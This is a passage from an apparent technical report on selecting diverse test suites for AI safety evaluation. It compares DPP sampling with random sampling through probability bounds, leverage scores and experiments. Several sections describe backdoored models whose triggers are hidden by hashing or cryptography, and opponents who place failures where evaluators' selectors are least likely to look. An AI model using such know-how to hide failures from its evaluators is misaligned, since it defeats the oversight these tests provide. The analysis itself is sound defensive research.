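Lyons also gives a theorem that the number of prompts a DPP draws from R has the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of independent coin tosses, one for each eigenvalue of K_R, with that eigenvalue as the chance of heads. For A and B, the eigenvalues are 0.654 (for what the paraphrases share) and 0.091 (for how they differ). The DPP misses both prompts when both tosses come up tails, which has probability 0.346 × 0.909, again 31.5%.

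### How much repulsion adds

A procedure that included A and B independently, each with the same 37.2% chance, would hit R only 60.6% of the time. The DPP hits R more often because it rarely picks twice from the same region, so more of its suites contain one pick from R and fewer contain none.

This holds for every region. The determinant of I − K_R is a squared volume, and arrows of given lengths span the largest volume when they are at right angles. The determinant therefore cannot exceed the product of the diagonal entries, an inequality that *The local weak limit of k-dimensional hypertrees* (2021) uses to bound the chance that a determinantal process includes every member of a group. Applied to a miss, it gives

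P(hit) ≥ 1 − Π (1 − K_ii)

where the product runs over the prompts in R. The right-hand side is the hit probability under independent choice with the same inclusion probabilities. A DPP is never worse than that.

There is also an upper limit, because the chance of at least one pick cannot exceed the average number of picks:

P(hit) ≤ Σ K_ii

This sum, which we call m, is the average number of prompts that the suite takes from R. The product in the lower bound is at most e^(−m), so m alone determines a narrow range for the hit probability.

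| Average number of picks in the region (m) | Hit probability is at least | Hit probability is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% |

Repulsion helps most when m is about 1, where it can raise the hit probability from 63% to 100%, a factor of 1.58. Repulsion adds almost nothing for a region that the suite seldom reaches. Suppose the region contains ten prompts, each with an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000. Independent choice hits the region 0.996% of the time, and repulsion can raise this to at most 1%. A DPP can reach such a region reliably only if its kernel gives those prompts larger inclusion probabilities.

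Both bounds also hold for a k-DPP if its own inclusion probabilities replace K_ii. The lower bound follows from negative association, meaning that more picks in one part of the pool never make picks in another part more likely. *Determinantal probability measures* proves this property for DPPs on a finite pool, and it still holds when the suite size is fixed. The determinant formula is different for a k-DPP, where the chance of a miss is the sum of the determinants of all k-prompt suites that avoid R, divided by the sum for all k-prompt suites. For large pools, *Asymptotic Equivalence of Fixed-size and Varying-size Determinantal Point Processes* (2018) recommends drawing suites with a k-DPP but calculating the inclusion probabilities from the matching ordinary DPP.

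The comparison with independent choice assumes the same inclusion probabilities as the DPP, but uniform random sampling has different ones. In the earlier example, the k-DPP was less likely than a uniform draw to choose B, so if the model failed only on B, the k-DPP would find the failure less often.

Tremblay, Barthelmé and Amblard (2018), in *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets*, similarly proved that for estimating a total from a small weighted sample, a DPP gives lower variance than independent choice with the same inclusion probabilities. This result doesn't determine which inclusion probabilities to use. In their problem, the ideal ones are proportional to each item's sensitivity, the largest share of the total that the item could account for. Sensitivities generally take too long to compute, so the paper uses heuristic kernels instead. Choosing inclusion probabilities is harder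 for safety evaluators, because the best ones for finding failures depend on where the failures are.

### Inclusion probabilities as leverage scores

Without quality scores, a prompt's inclusion probability depends on how well the rest of the pool can stand in for it. For an ordinary DPP,

K_ii = h_i / (1 + h_i)

Here h_i is the part of L_ii left after predicting prompt i as well as possible from the others, with a penalty that discourages extreme predictions. In symbols, h_i = L_ii − ℓᵀ(I + L_rest)⁻¹ℓ, where L_rest is the kernel without prompt i and ℓ lists the similarities between prompt i and the rest. In the example, h is 0.99 for C, which has little in common with the other two, and 0.59 for A, because B can partly replace it. These values give the inclusion probabilities of 50% for C and 37% for A.

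Statisticians call K_ii the ridge leverage score. In *Diversity sampling is an implicit regularization for kernel methods*, Fanuel, Schreurs and Suykens (2020) describe it as a measure of a data point's importance or "outlierness". They write the kernel as L = S/α, where S is the table of similarities and α is a positive number. Lowering α raises every leverage score, and therefore the average subset size.

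If the pool contains c exact copies of one prompt, unrelated to any other prompt and with L_ii = 1, each copy has a leverage score of 1/(1 + c). The group's scores add up to c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a single prompt, 91% for ten copies and 99.99% for 9,990 copies. More copies raise the chance that the DPP picks one member of the group, but the total cannot exceed 1. Under uniform sampling, a group's expected number of picks grows in proportion to its size. A large group therefore loses most of its advantage under a DPP, which leaves places in the suite for smaller groups.

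### Leverage and density

Real pools contain few exact copies, but some parts of the embedding space are much more crowded than others. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, proved how leverage depends on crowding for a broad class of kernels. If p is the density of points around a prompt, then in the limit of weak regularisation

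leverage score ∝ p^(d/(2s) − 1)

Here d is the dimension of the space, and s is the smoothness of the kernel. A Sobolev kernel of smoothness s corresponds to functions whose derivatives up to order s have finite average squares, so a larger s rules out sharper peaks and jumps. The theorem requires s to be greater than d/2, so the exponent is always negative and prompts in sparse regions have higher scores.

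The proof treats leverage as the answer to an optimisation problem. Take a function f that must equal 1 at the prompt in question, and make the following cost as small as possible:

average of f² over the pool + λ × (roughness of f)

The leverage score is inversely proportional to the minimum value of the objective. In a crowded region, f is large at many neighbouring points unless it forms a narrow peak, and narrow peaks are rough, so the objective is large either way. In a sparse region, a smooth f can equal 1 at the prompt without being large at many other points, so the minimum is smaller and the leverage score is higher. The regularisation strength λ sets how heavily roughness counts. For a pool of n prompts, λ equals α/n, so weak regularisation corresponds to a large suite.

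The number of picks a region gets per unit of volume is the leverage score of each prompt times the density, which is proportional to p^(d/(2s)). If d = 2 and s = 4, and one region is 10,000 times sparser than another, each prompt in the sparse region has a leverage score 10,000^0.75 = 1,000 times as high. The sparse region has only a ten-thousandth as many prompts per unit of volume, so it gets a tenth as many picks, compared with a ten-thousandth under uniform sampling.

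This correction weakens sharply in high dimensions unless the kernel's smoothness increases with the dimension. The theorem covers the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖), a standard example. Its smoothness is (d + 1)/2, only just above the minimum, and its exponent is −1/(d + 1). The table applies the formula to a region 10,000 times sparser than another.

| Kernel and dimension | Leverage score of each prompt, relative to the dense region | Picks per unit of volume, relative to the dense region |
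|---|---|---|
| Smoothness 4, d = 2 | 1,000 times | 1/10 |
| Laplace, d = 2 | 22 times | 1/464 |
| Laplace, d = 10 | 2.3 times | 1/4,329 |
| Laplace, d = 768 | 1.01 times | 1/9,881 |
| Uniform sampling | the same | 1/10,000 |

By this formula, sampling with the Laplace kernel is practically uniform in 768 dimensions, a common embedding size. Real prompts may vary along far fewer than 768 independent directions, which would make the correction stronger, but the theorem assumes points that fill the whole space.

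The formula also holds only in the limit, and a finite pool can be far from it. If a pool of 60,000 prompts is divided between two regions of equal volume, one 10,000 times denser than the other, the sparse region contains about six prompts. With d = 2 and s = 4, the formula would give that region 18 of the 200 places in a suite, three times as many prompts as it has. Pauwels and colleagues show that if regularisation is too weak for the size of the pool, the scores no longer reflect density. Every score approaches 1, because with so little penalty on roughness each point can have its own narrow peak.

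Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that their theorem doesn't hold for the Gaussian kernel, so we can't infer from the kernel's infinite smoothness that it spreads picks evenly over the space regardless of density. In their simulations, a jump in density affected the Gaussian kernel's scores well beyond the jump itself, whereas the effect stayed local with the kernels that the theorem covers. They confirmed the formula numerically in one dimension with a Matérn kernel, whose smoothness is adjustable.

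Tremblay and colleagues prove that a DPP with a kernel based on polynomials of the data has a rebalancing property in the limit, so it draws from every cluster even if some are much smaller than others. The kernels that evaluators would normally use for prompts don't have this guarantee.

### Two clusters and a thousand junk prompts

A k-DPP can be much better than random sampling at finding a rare failure, but it can easily lose this advantage. Suppose the pool contains 9,990 copies of one prompt and ten copies of another. The model fails only on the second, and the suite has room for two prompts. Two copies of the same prompt have a determinant of zero, so the k-DPP always takes one of each and finds the failure. Two random draws find it 0.2% of the time. Random sampling would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding it.

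The k-DPP gives each of the ten copies an inclusion probability of 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 5,000 under random sampling. The large cluster can fill only one of the two places, however many copies it contains.

We now add 1,000 junk prompts, such as random strings of characters or scraps of web-page code, and assume that each is unrelated to everything else in the pool. (With cosine similarity, this takes an embedding of at least 1,002 dimensions, but a narrow Gaussian kernel has nearly the same effect.) The k-DPP draws each kind of pair with a probability proportional to the sum of the determinants for pairs of that kind.

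| Pair | Sum of determinants | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large cluster and small cluster | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Large cluster and junk | 9,990,000 | 94.2% |
| Small cluster and junk | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two junk prompts | 499,500 | 4.7% |

The chance of reaching the small cluster falls from 100% to 1.0%, which is still more than five times the 0.18% chance under random sampling from the enlarged pool. Of all picks, 52% are junk. The k-DPP treats every isolated prompt as a new kind of input, whether or not it could reveal a failure.

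A larger suite makes the advantage over random sampling clearer. With 200 prompts, the k-DPP reaches the small cluster 71% of the time, compared with 17% for random sampling. But the k-DPP can take only one copy from each cluster, so on average about 198 of the 200 prompts are junk.

Near-copies can reduce a k-DPP's chance of reaching the small cluster as much as junk prompts can. Suppose the pool has no junk prompts, but the members of each cluster are close paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 instead of exact copies. Two paraphrases from the large cluster then have a determinant of 0.19 instead of 0. Each such pair is less likely than a mixed pair, but there are about 500 times as many of them, so with two picks the k-DPP reaches the small cluster only 1.0% of the time.

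| Similarity within each cluster | Chance that a k-DPP of two reaches the small cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 100% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% |

The chance at 0.9 is the same as with the 1,000 junk prompts because the small differences among the 9,990 paraphrases add up to about as much variety. Without the eigenvalue for what the paraphrases share, their eigenvalues sum to 999, compared with 1,000 for the junk prompts. A suite of 200 also has nearly the same chance in both cases, 71%.

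Greedy selection behaves differently because the number of near-copies doesn't affect it. After choosing a prompt from the large cluster, it compares the remaining prompts one by one. A paraphrase would multiply the determinant by 0.19 and a member of the small cluster would multiply it by 1, so it always chooses the member of the small cluster. Junk is a more serious problem for greedy selection. If the small cluster has a similarity of 0.01 to the large one and the junk prompts have none, it takes all 1,000 junk prompts before any from the small cluster. A greedy suite of 200 that starts in the large cluster would therefore miss the failure.

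Quality scores can help if evaluators can recognise the junk. Giving each junk prompt a quality score of 0.1 divides its weight by 100, and a k-DPP that selects two prompts then reaches the small cluster of exact copies 50% of the time instead of 1.0%. However, it is hard to tell junk from rare but important prompts. An automatic filter that lowers the scores of odd-looking prompts would also penalise a confused message from someone in a crisis or a strangely worded attack that works.

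### Evidence that such sampling helps in sparse regions

Some experiments on images and tables of numbers support the theory, although none involve safety tests. Schreurs, Fanuel and colleagues (2021), in *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied models that learn from examples to generate new images or data points. Such models often leave out uncommon types, so the researchers drew training examples with probabilities proportional to their leverage scores. They used no repulsion between the examples, so the experiments show what the inclusion probabilities can achieve on their own.

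One test used artificial data with 25 clusters, ten of which were a twentieth as common as the others. A standard model generated points from 8.3 of the clusters on average, and adding leverage-score sampling raised this to 20.4. Another test used images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, with 2 a twentieth as common as each of the others. A model designed to avoid leaving types out produced 142 images of a 2 among 10,000, and 1,461 when leverage-score sampling was added.

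The results depended heavily on the embedding, because a rare type gets high leverage scores only if the embedding separates it from the common ones. In a test with colour photographs, where frogs were the rare type, the standard method produced 18 frogs among 10,000 images. Leverage scores based on features from a separate, pre-trained image classifier raised this to 1,155. When Schreurs and colleagues instead took the features from a part of the model that was still in training, they got only 139.

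Fanuel and colleagues tested k-DPPs themselves. In one experiment, they drew points from five artificial clusters of very different sizes. Uniform sampling often reached only three of the clusters, while the k-DPP reached all five. In other experiments, they fitted a regression model using a selected subset of a dataset as reference points and measured the errors on held-out data. Compared with uniform sampling, the k-DPP gave similar errors on the 70% of test points with the lowest leverage scores (the bulk) and much smaller errors on the other 30% (the tail).

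These experiments are less demanding than a search for rare failures because the tail made up 30% of the test points and the selected subsets were large. For example, Fanuel and colleagues chose 294 reference points from a dataset of 4,177 items, or 7%, while a suite of 200 prompts from a pool of 60,000 is about 0.3%. They also used leverage scores to define the tail, which favours a method that selects by leverage. The results show that the k-DPP improves performance in sparse regions, but not that errors are more frequent or more serious there.

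The benefit of diverse sampling can be small when the aim is good average performance. In an illustration with 1,000 artificial points, Fanuel and colleagues found only a minor difference in the total error, even though diverse sampling was clearly better in the sparse parts. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with language models. The paper uses greedy k-DPP selection to choose a small reference set for estimating how confident a model is in its answers. This gave no large improvement over a uniform random choice, but the method was kept because it helped slightly.

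Fanuel and colleagues also give evidence of the junk problem. To study the effect of diversity, they used an algorithm that swaps points in and out of a subset until its determinant reaches a chosen value. More diverse subsets usually gave better results. But when a dataset contained outliers, subsets with an extremely large determinant could give worse results, as happened when they clustered a dataset of glass samples.

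### Nothing outside the pool

Kulesza and Taskar define a DPP as a distribution over subsets of a fixed collection. If the pool contains no prompt from the failure region, R is empty and the hit probability is zero, whatever the kernel, quality scores or suite size.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) deals with the same limit in PoolDPP, a method for choosing a diverse set from all the texts a language model could write. Because there are infinitely many, the model first writes a finite pool, and the method then runs a k-DPP on that pool. The result approaches the ideal k-DPP as the pool grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N for a pool of N texts. For any given pool, though, even the best possible subset can include only texts that the model happened to write.

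If evaluators generate the pool by independent draws, the earlier formula for random sampling also applies to the pool. A kind of prompt that makes up a fraction p of the generator's output is missing from a pool of N prompts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With N = 60,000, this probability is 0.25% for p = 1/10,000 and 55% for p = 1/100,000. Diverse selection can therefore reduce the number of prompts evaluators have to run, but not the number they have to generate or collect.

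Evaluators may enlarge the pool because generating prompts usually costs much less than testing a model on them. This can make a k-DPP less likely to reach a small cluster, because the added prompts can take up places in the suite. In the example with exact copies, increasing the number of junk prompts from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers a 200-prompt k-DPP's chance of reaching the small cluster from 71% to 17%. Random sampling from the larger pool would reach it 10% of the time.

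Removing duplicates also changes the odds. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* points out that in a k-DPP the weights of identical copies add up, even though no suite can contain two of them. Together, the ten copies in the small cluster therefore count ten times as much as a single junk prompt. If evaluators reduce each cluster to one copy before selecting 200 prompts from the pool with 1,000 junk prompts, all 1,002 remaining prompts are equally likely to be selected. The chance of including the prompt the model fails on drops from 71% to 20%.

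## Theory: failures without structure, and opponents who adapt

In the examples so far, the failing prompts were close to one another and unlike the rest of the pool, so a k-DPP had a good chance of finding them. Failures may instead be scattered among safe prompts with no pattern that an embedding captures, or an opponent may place them where the k-DPP is least likely to select them.

### Triggers scattered at random

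*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a model that behaves safely except on certain inputs, called triggers. A hash function converts each input x into a random-looking number h(x) between 0 and 1, so changing one word of a prompt produces an unrelated number. An input is a trigger if h(x) is below a threshold ε. If ε is 1/10,000, every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a trigger, regardless of its topic or how similar it is to a trigger.

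Suppose an evaluator sends m different prompts and chooses each one after reading the answers to the earlier ones. Until the first hit, every answer is exactly what a safe model would have given. The evaluator learns that those particular prompts are not triggers, but this says nothing about any other prompt, so the next one again has a chance of ε. The sum of the m chances is an upper limit:

P(at least one hit) ≤ mε

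For m = 200 and ε = 1/10,000, the limit is 2%. The exact probability is 1.98% for any 200 different prompts, whether a k-DPP, greedy selection or adaptive search chooses them, and it is the same for independent random sampling. Repeating a prompt lowers the probability because it wastes a test.

The same is true of a finite pool. If six failing prompts are scattered at random through a pool of 60,000, any suite of 200 distinct prompts has a 1.98% chance of containing at least one of them.

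The hash function h can be simple. Srivastava uses a polynomial with m random coefficients. Just as two points determine a straight line, m points determine a polynomial with m coefficients. Someone who knows h at m − 1 inputs therefore knows nothing about its value at any other input. A polynomial with 200 coefficients is enough to remove any advantage an evaluator with 200 queries would have.

### What the worst case assumes

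Srivastava's broader subject is how test prompts differ from real use. Triggers have a probability of at most ε under the test distribution and at least δ under the deployment distribution. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, although a driver in a snowy region encounters it on nearly every trip.

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 10% of real ones, and the model fails on every trigger and nowhere else. Its failure rate in use is 10%, compared with zero for a safe model. A random suite of 200 contains no trigger 98% of the time, and the evaluator then cannot tell the two models apart. Srivastava proves that, however the evaluator estimates the failure rate, the average error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

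(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Here L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, which is 1 in this example. The minimum error is about 2.5 percentage points.

This second result applies only to evaluators who sample at random from the test distribution. A DPP might do better in the snow example, because snowy scenes probably look alike and could form a small cluster in the pool.

The hash result applies to every selector, but hashing alone cannot make triggers much more common in deployment than in testing. A random hash makes every input equally likely to be a trigger, so the average share of triggers is ε under both distributions. Such failures can still matter for a popular service. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were a trigger, a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day would fail about 100 times a day.

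Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers both hard to find and common in deployment. Each input has two parts and is a trigger only if a secret function maps the second part to the first. Someone with the key can construct matching pairs, so every input in deployment could be a trigger. An evaluator without the key has to guess, and if each part is 128 bits long, each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The proof relies on the standard but unproven assumption that such functions exist. It also requires that the evaluator cannot compute the function, because anyone who could would be able to pick a second part and calculate the matching first part. The construction is therefore a much better description of a backdoor deliberately built into a model than of an accidental flaw.

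The random-sampling and hash results both assume that evaluators see only the model's outputs, and that the model behaves exactly like a safe one on every input other than a trigger. The second assumption is very strong, because a real model may show signs that a failure is near, such as an answer that partly complies with a harmful request. An evaluator who notices these signs can try similar prompts and get closer to the failure, which is how adaptive search can beat random sampling.

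Srivastava says the results concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The results do show that no selector can beat random sampling on every possible model. Any argument for diverse selection must therefore depend on some fact about where real models fail.

### What the shape of a failure region is worth

Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, considered a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region but not its location. They compared the best possible method for this tester with random testing, which draws inputs uniformly and can draw the same one twice. They found that even the best method needs, on average, at least half as many tests as random testing to find the first failure.

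*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) outlines the proof. It assumes that the failure region is a single connected area and that every location is equally likely, because the tester knows nothing about where the region is. The best method places tests on a regular grid, spaced so that a test falls inside the region wherever the region lies. *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) compares this to designing a fishing net for fish that all have the same size and shape.

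If the region takes up a fraction θ of the input space, the grid has about 1/θ points, and one of them lies in the region. The tester is equally likely to reach that point at any stage, so finding it takes (1/θ + 1)/2 tests on average. Random testing takes 1/θ on average. For θ = 1/10,000, the grid takes about 5,000 tests and random testing about 10,000.

Apart from small effects at the edges of the space, no method can beat the grid. A single test can detect the region in at most a fraction θ of its possible locations, so k tests find it with probability at most kθ. The grid achieves this maximum at every step because no two of its tests cover the same locations. Using earlier answers to choose later tests doesn't help, since every answer before the first failure is a pass.

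The factor of two applies to the average number of tests. The grid needs 9,500 tests to find the region with 95% probability, less than a third of the 29,956 that random testing needs. The advantage almost disappears with a small suite. With 200 tests, the grid finds the region 2.00% of the time and random testing finds it 1.98% of the time. Chen and Merkel's limit also holds when there are several connected failure regions.

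In the earlier example with two clusters of exact copies, a k-DPP needed far fewer than half as many tests as random sampling. This doesn't contradict the limit, because Chen and Merkel assume that the failure is equally likely to be anywhere in the space that random testing draws from. In the example, the failure was in a cluster that made up 0.1% of the pool, and the k-DPP drew half of the suite from that cluster.

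The advantage of a k-DPP over random sampling therefore depends on which kinds of prompt produce the failures. It does much better if uncommon kinds account for a far larger share of the failures than of the pool. If each kind's share of the failures matches its share of the pool, the advantage is small at best.

Evaluators can also focus tests on the inputs where they expect failures. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) studied methods that divide the input space into parts and test each part separately. They found that dividing the space is more valuable when testers define narrow parts around the failures they expect. A quality score can focus a DPP in the same way, provided it reflects knowledge of where the model is likely to fail.

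Evaluators who don't want to bet on where failures lie can use proportional sampling, which divides the pool into parts and draws from each in proportion to its size. Suppose the model fails on 20% of a pool and all these failures are in one half. Two independent draws from the whole pool find a failure 36% of the time. One draw from each half finds a failure 40% of the time, because the model fails on 40% of the prompts in the bad half. Chen, Kuo and colleagues explain in the 2015 paper that proportional sampling never has a lower chance of finding a failure than random testing with the same number of tests, however testers divide the inputs.

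The proportionality guarantee is of little use for very small clusters. In a suite of 200 prompts, the proportional share of a cluster with 0.1% of the pool is only 0.2 prompts. A k-DPP can reach such clusters more often because it doesn't sample in proportion to cluster size, but this also means the guarantee no longer holds.

### An opponent who picks the region

An opponent may study how evaluators test and then choose where the model fails. Suppose the inputs fall into M regions of equal size, and an evaluator can test k of them. The opponent picks one region and makes the model fail there.

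If the opponent knows the suite, the evaluator never finds the failure, because the opponent places it in a region the suite doesn't cover. If the evaluator instead draws k of the M regions uniformly at random and the opponent cannot see the draw, each region has a k/M chance of being tested, so knowing the rule doesn't help the opponent. With 10,000 regions and 200 tests, the evaluator finds the failure 2% of the time.

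No other method can guarantee an inclusion probability above k/M against an opponent who knows the probabilities. The inclusion probabilities of all M regions add up to k, so their average is k/M. At least one region must be at or below that average, and the opponent will pick the region with the lowest probability.

| How the evaluator picks 200 of 10,000 regions | What the opponent knows | Chance of finding the failure |
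|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | The rule, but not the draw | 2% |
| Random draw in which half the regions are three times as likely as the others | The rule, but not the draw | 1% |
| Fixed suite | The suite | 0% |
| Greedy DPP selection | The pool, kernel and quality scores | 0% |

The second row applies to any k-DPP with these inclusion probabilities, because repulsion between regions does not help when the failure occupies only one region. A k-DPP's guarantee against an informed opponent is the inclusion probability of its least likely region, which can be far below k/M. Greedy selection offers no guarantee even if evaluators never publish the suite, because it follows a fixed rule and an opponent with the same pool, kernel and quality scores can usually reproduce the suite exactly.

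An opponent can also exploit the embedding. Suppose the large cluster in the earlier pool, the one with two clusters and 1,000 junk prompts, consists of 9,990 different prompts that the embedding model places at the same point. The opponent makes the model fail on just one of them, perhaps the one that contains a secret password. A k-DPP treats these prompts as duplicates and can choose at most one, so it includes the failing prompt about 0.01% of the time. A random suite of 200 includes it 1.8% of the time, about 180 times as often.

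The earlier hit probabilities are for a failure region that stays the same whichever sampling method evaluators choose. With an opponent who adapts, the location of the failures depends on the method, so that assumption is wrong. Quality scores based on past attacks have the same problem, because they describe where attackers used to succeed. Attackers who learn what evaluators now test, including language models trained for the purpose, can attack elsewhere.

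Developers can unintentionally act as the opponent if they repeatedly test a model against the same suite and fix every failure it reveals. The only failures left are then those the suite misses, so the model passes every test even if the fixes haven't changed its behavior on any other prompt.

### Keeping suites secret and drawing new ones

A secret suite is useful as long as the opponent cannot predict it. If evaluators draw it uniformly and keep it secret, its chance of finding the opponent's failure is still k/M. Reusing the suite doesn't improve that chance, because a suite that misses a fixed region once will always miss it. Reuse also gives others more opportunities to learn its contents.

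Drawing a new suite for each round of testing gives evaluators another chance to find the failure. If that chance is 2% per round, the probability of finding the failure at least once is 18% over 10 rounds and 64% over 50. These figures hold even if the opponent moves the failure between rounds, as long as each draw is uniform, independent of the earlier ones and hidden until the test.

If a failure stays in place, evaluators search more efficiently by excluding prompts they have already used. Ten rounds without repeats cover 2,000 of the 10,000 regions and find the failure 20% of the time. But if an opponent knows the old suites and the rule against repeats, the safest place to put a failure is in a region that evaluators have already tested. Evaluators who face an opponent therefore need to leave some chance of returning to old regions.

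Fresh draws make a k-DPP's suites unpredictable, but they do not equalise its inclusion probabilities. An opponent who knows the kernel can stay in the region it is least likely to sample, round after round. As a simple safeguard, evaluators can draw half the suite uniformly and half with a k-DPP. In the example above, the uniform half guarantees every region a 1% chance, whatever the kernel.

### Random selection in regression

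The theory of linear regression has a similar result about the value of randomness. *Reverse iterative volume sampling for linear regression* (Dereziński and Warmuth, 2018) studies a learner who knows all the inputs but can obtain only a few of the responses. The learner chooses which responses to obtain, fits a linear model to them, and uses it to predict the rest. If the inputs have d dimensions and the learner chooses d of them by volume sampling, a type of DPP, the expected total squared error is d + 1 times the smallest any linear model could achieve, whatever the responses are.

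A small example shows why the choice has to be random. Suppose there are 100 inputs, all with the value 1, and the learner can see the response for only one. An opponent who knows which input the learner will choose gives that input a response of 1 and all the others 0. The learner then predicts 1 everywhere, for a total squared error of 99. The best prediction is 0.01, with a total squared error of 0.99, so the learner's error is 100 times larger than the best model's.

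If the learner chooses at random after the opponent has set the responses, it picks the odd one out only 1% of the time. Otherwise it predicts 0 everywhere, with an error of 1. The average error is 1.98, exactly twice the minimum, which matches the theorem. *Leveraged volume sampling for linear regression* (2018) likewise states that an algorithm must randomise to guard against worst-case responses.

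The random learner keeps its average error low even though it misses the one unusual response 99% of the time. This is a good outcome for regression, because a single odd value matters little to the total, but in a safety evaluation that value may be the dangerous answer. The guarantee supports random selection for estimating averages against an opponent, but it doesn't show that a DPP can find the failure the opponent has hidden.

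### Why a small suite cannot cover a high-dimensional space

If a test suite is spread so evenly that every possible prompt has a tested prompt nearby, it is certain to hit every failure region above a certain size. This works in two or three dimensions, but the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

Suppose all prompts lie in a ball of radius 1, and every failure region is a ball of radius 1/2 centred somewhere inside it. A test hits a failure region if it lies within 1/2 of the region's centre, so a hit is certain only if balls of radius 1/2 around the tests cover the whole unit ball. In d dimensions, each smaller ball has 1/2ᵈ of the unit ball's volume, so covering the unit ball takes at least 2ᵈ tests, and more in practice because the smaller balls overlap. That means at least 1,024 tests in 10 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in 50.

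The same argument gives the smallest radius at which 200 balls could possibly cover the unit ball, which is 200^(−1/d).

| Dimensions | Balls of radius 1/2 needed, at least | Radius needed with 200 balls, at least | Width of a cube that fills 1/10,000 of a unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 768 | 10²³¹ | 0.99 | 0.99 |

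With 200 tests in 50 dimensions, some possible prompts must be at least 0.90 away from the nearest test, which is almost the radius of the space. The last column shows that a region can extend across most of the space in every direction and still have a tiny volume. In 10 dimensions, a cube that fills 1/10,000 of the space is 40% as wide as the space.

For a failure region of a given probability, random sampling needs the same number of draws in any number of dimensions, so the 30,000 draws calculated earlier for a probability of 1/10,000 are always enough. But methods that spread tests out can lose their advantage as the dimension rises. In *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) simulated cube-shaped failure regions that filled between 1/100 and 1/10,000 of a space with 1 to 10 dimensions. They tried fast versions of two spreading methods. One generates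 ten random candidates and picks the one farthest from the earlier tests, and the other rejects candidates that are too close to an earlier test.

Both methods needed fewer tests than random testing in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions, the first became worse than random testing and the second only matched it. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) suggests that part of the problem may be that too many tests tend to be placed near the boundary of the space. Correcting for this reduces the problem but does not solve it. According to the survey, it is unlikely that any method works equally well in all dimensions.

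These simulations did not include DPPs, and they drew inputs evenly from a cube, which is very different from a pool of real prompts. But greedy DPP selection also favours points far from those already chosen, so it may have a similar weakness. In a pool of prompts, the points at the edges may be the junk prompts that took up so many places in the earlier examples.

### What would have to be true for diversity to work

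These arguments may not apply in practice. Real failures tend to cluster, as studies of numerical software have found, and prompts don't necessarily vary in 768 independent ways just because their embedding has 768 numbers. If the pool lies close to a surface with only a few dimensions, the evaluator only has to cover that surface.

A suite of 200 prompts could cover the surface only if the surface had very few dimensions. Covering a unit ball with balls of radius 1/2 takes at least 128 of them in seven dimensions and at least 256 in eight, so 200 prompts may not be enough in seven dimensions and cannot be enough in eight or more. With more dimensions, the failure regions would have to be larger to guarantee that the suite finds them all. A suite can still find many failures without full coverage, but the chance of missing one rises as the gaps between tests grow.

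The failures must also cluster in the embedding that the selector uses. Chen, Kuo and colleagues write in the 2009 paper that a distance between two inputs should estimate how likely they are to fail in the same way. Embeddings of prompts usually reflect topic and wording instead. The earlier user believes a router is putting thoughts into their head, and other users might express delusions in questions about televisions, neighbours or medicine. A model that misses signs of psychosis could fail on all of these prompts for the same reason, but an embedding based mainly on topic would scatter them among thousands of ordinary questions. In that embedding, the failures would look much like the output of a random hash.

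Evaluators can check for clustering by testing the nearest neighbours of a known failure in the embedding space. If the model fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts overall but on 1 in 10 of these neighbours, the failures cluster. If the neighbours fail no more often than other prompts, spreading the suite across the embedding space has no advantage over random sampling for failures of this kind. But the check could make clustering look more common than it is, because evaluators can only start from failures they have found, and clustered failures may be easier to find.

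Clustering and low dimension also help less against an attacker. The low-dimensional surface describes the prompts in the pool, and an attacker can write prompts far from it. Even within the pool, an attacker who knows that the selector relies on failures being in sparse areas has a reason to hide them in crowded ones.

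## Experiments on shrinking benchmarks

Theory alone can't settle whether diverse selection beats random sampling, because the answer depends on how real models behave. Many of the comparisons on real prompts come from researchers who want to make benchmarks cheaper to run. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) defines the task as finding the k prompts that best reconstruct a model's score on the whole benchmark. The goal is to estimate an average rather than find failures, but the experiments still show how much each selection method improves on random sampling.

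### How rival selectors treat an isolated prompt

Facility location scores a suite A by how well it represents the pool V:

f(A) = Σ_{i∈V} max_{j∈A} w_ij

Here w_ij is the similarity between prompts i and j, so each prompt in the pool contributes its similarity to the closest prompt in the suite. A greedy method repeatedly adds the prompt that raises the total most. An isolated prompt adds only its own contribution of 1, while a prompt with many similar prompts in the pool also raises their contributions.

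This makes facility location much less vulnerable to junk than a DPP. The earlier pool had 9,990 copies of one prompt, ten copies of another on which the model fails, and 1,000 unrelated junk prompts. A copy from the large cluster adds 9,990 to the total, a copy from the small cluster adds 10, and a junk prompt adds 1. Facility location therefore always picks the failing prompt second, while a k-DPP that selects two prompts includes it only 1.0% of the time. But if the pool contained just one copy of the failing prompt, that copy would add only 1, the same as a junk prompt.

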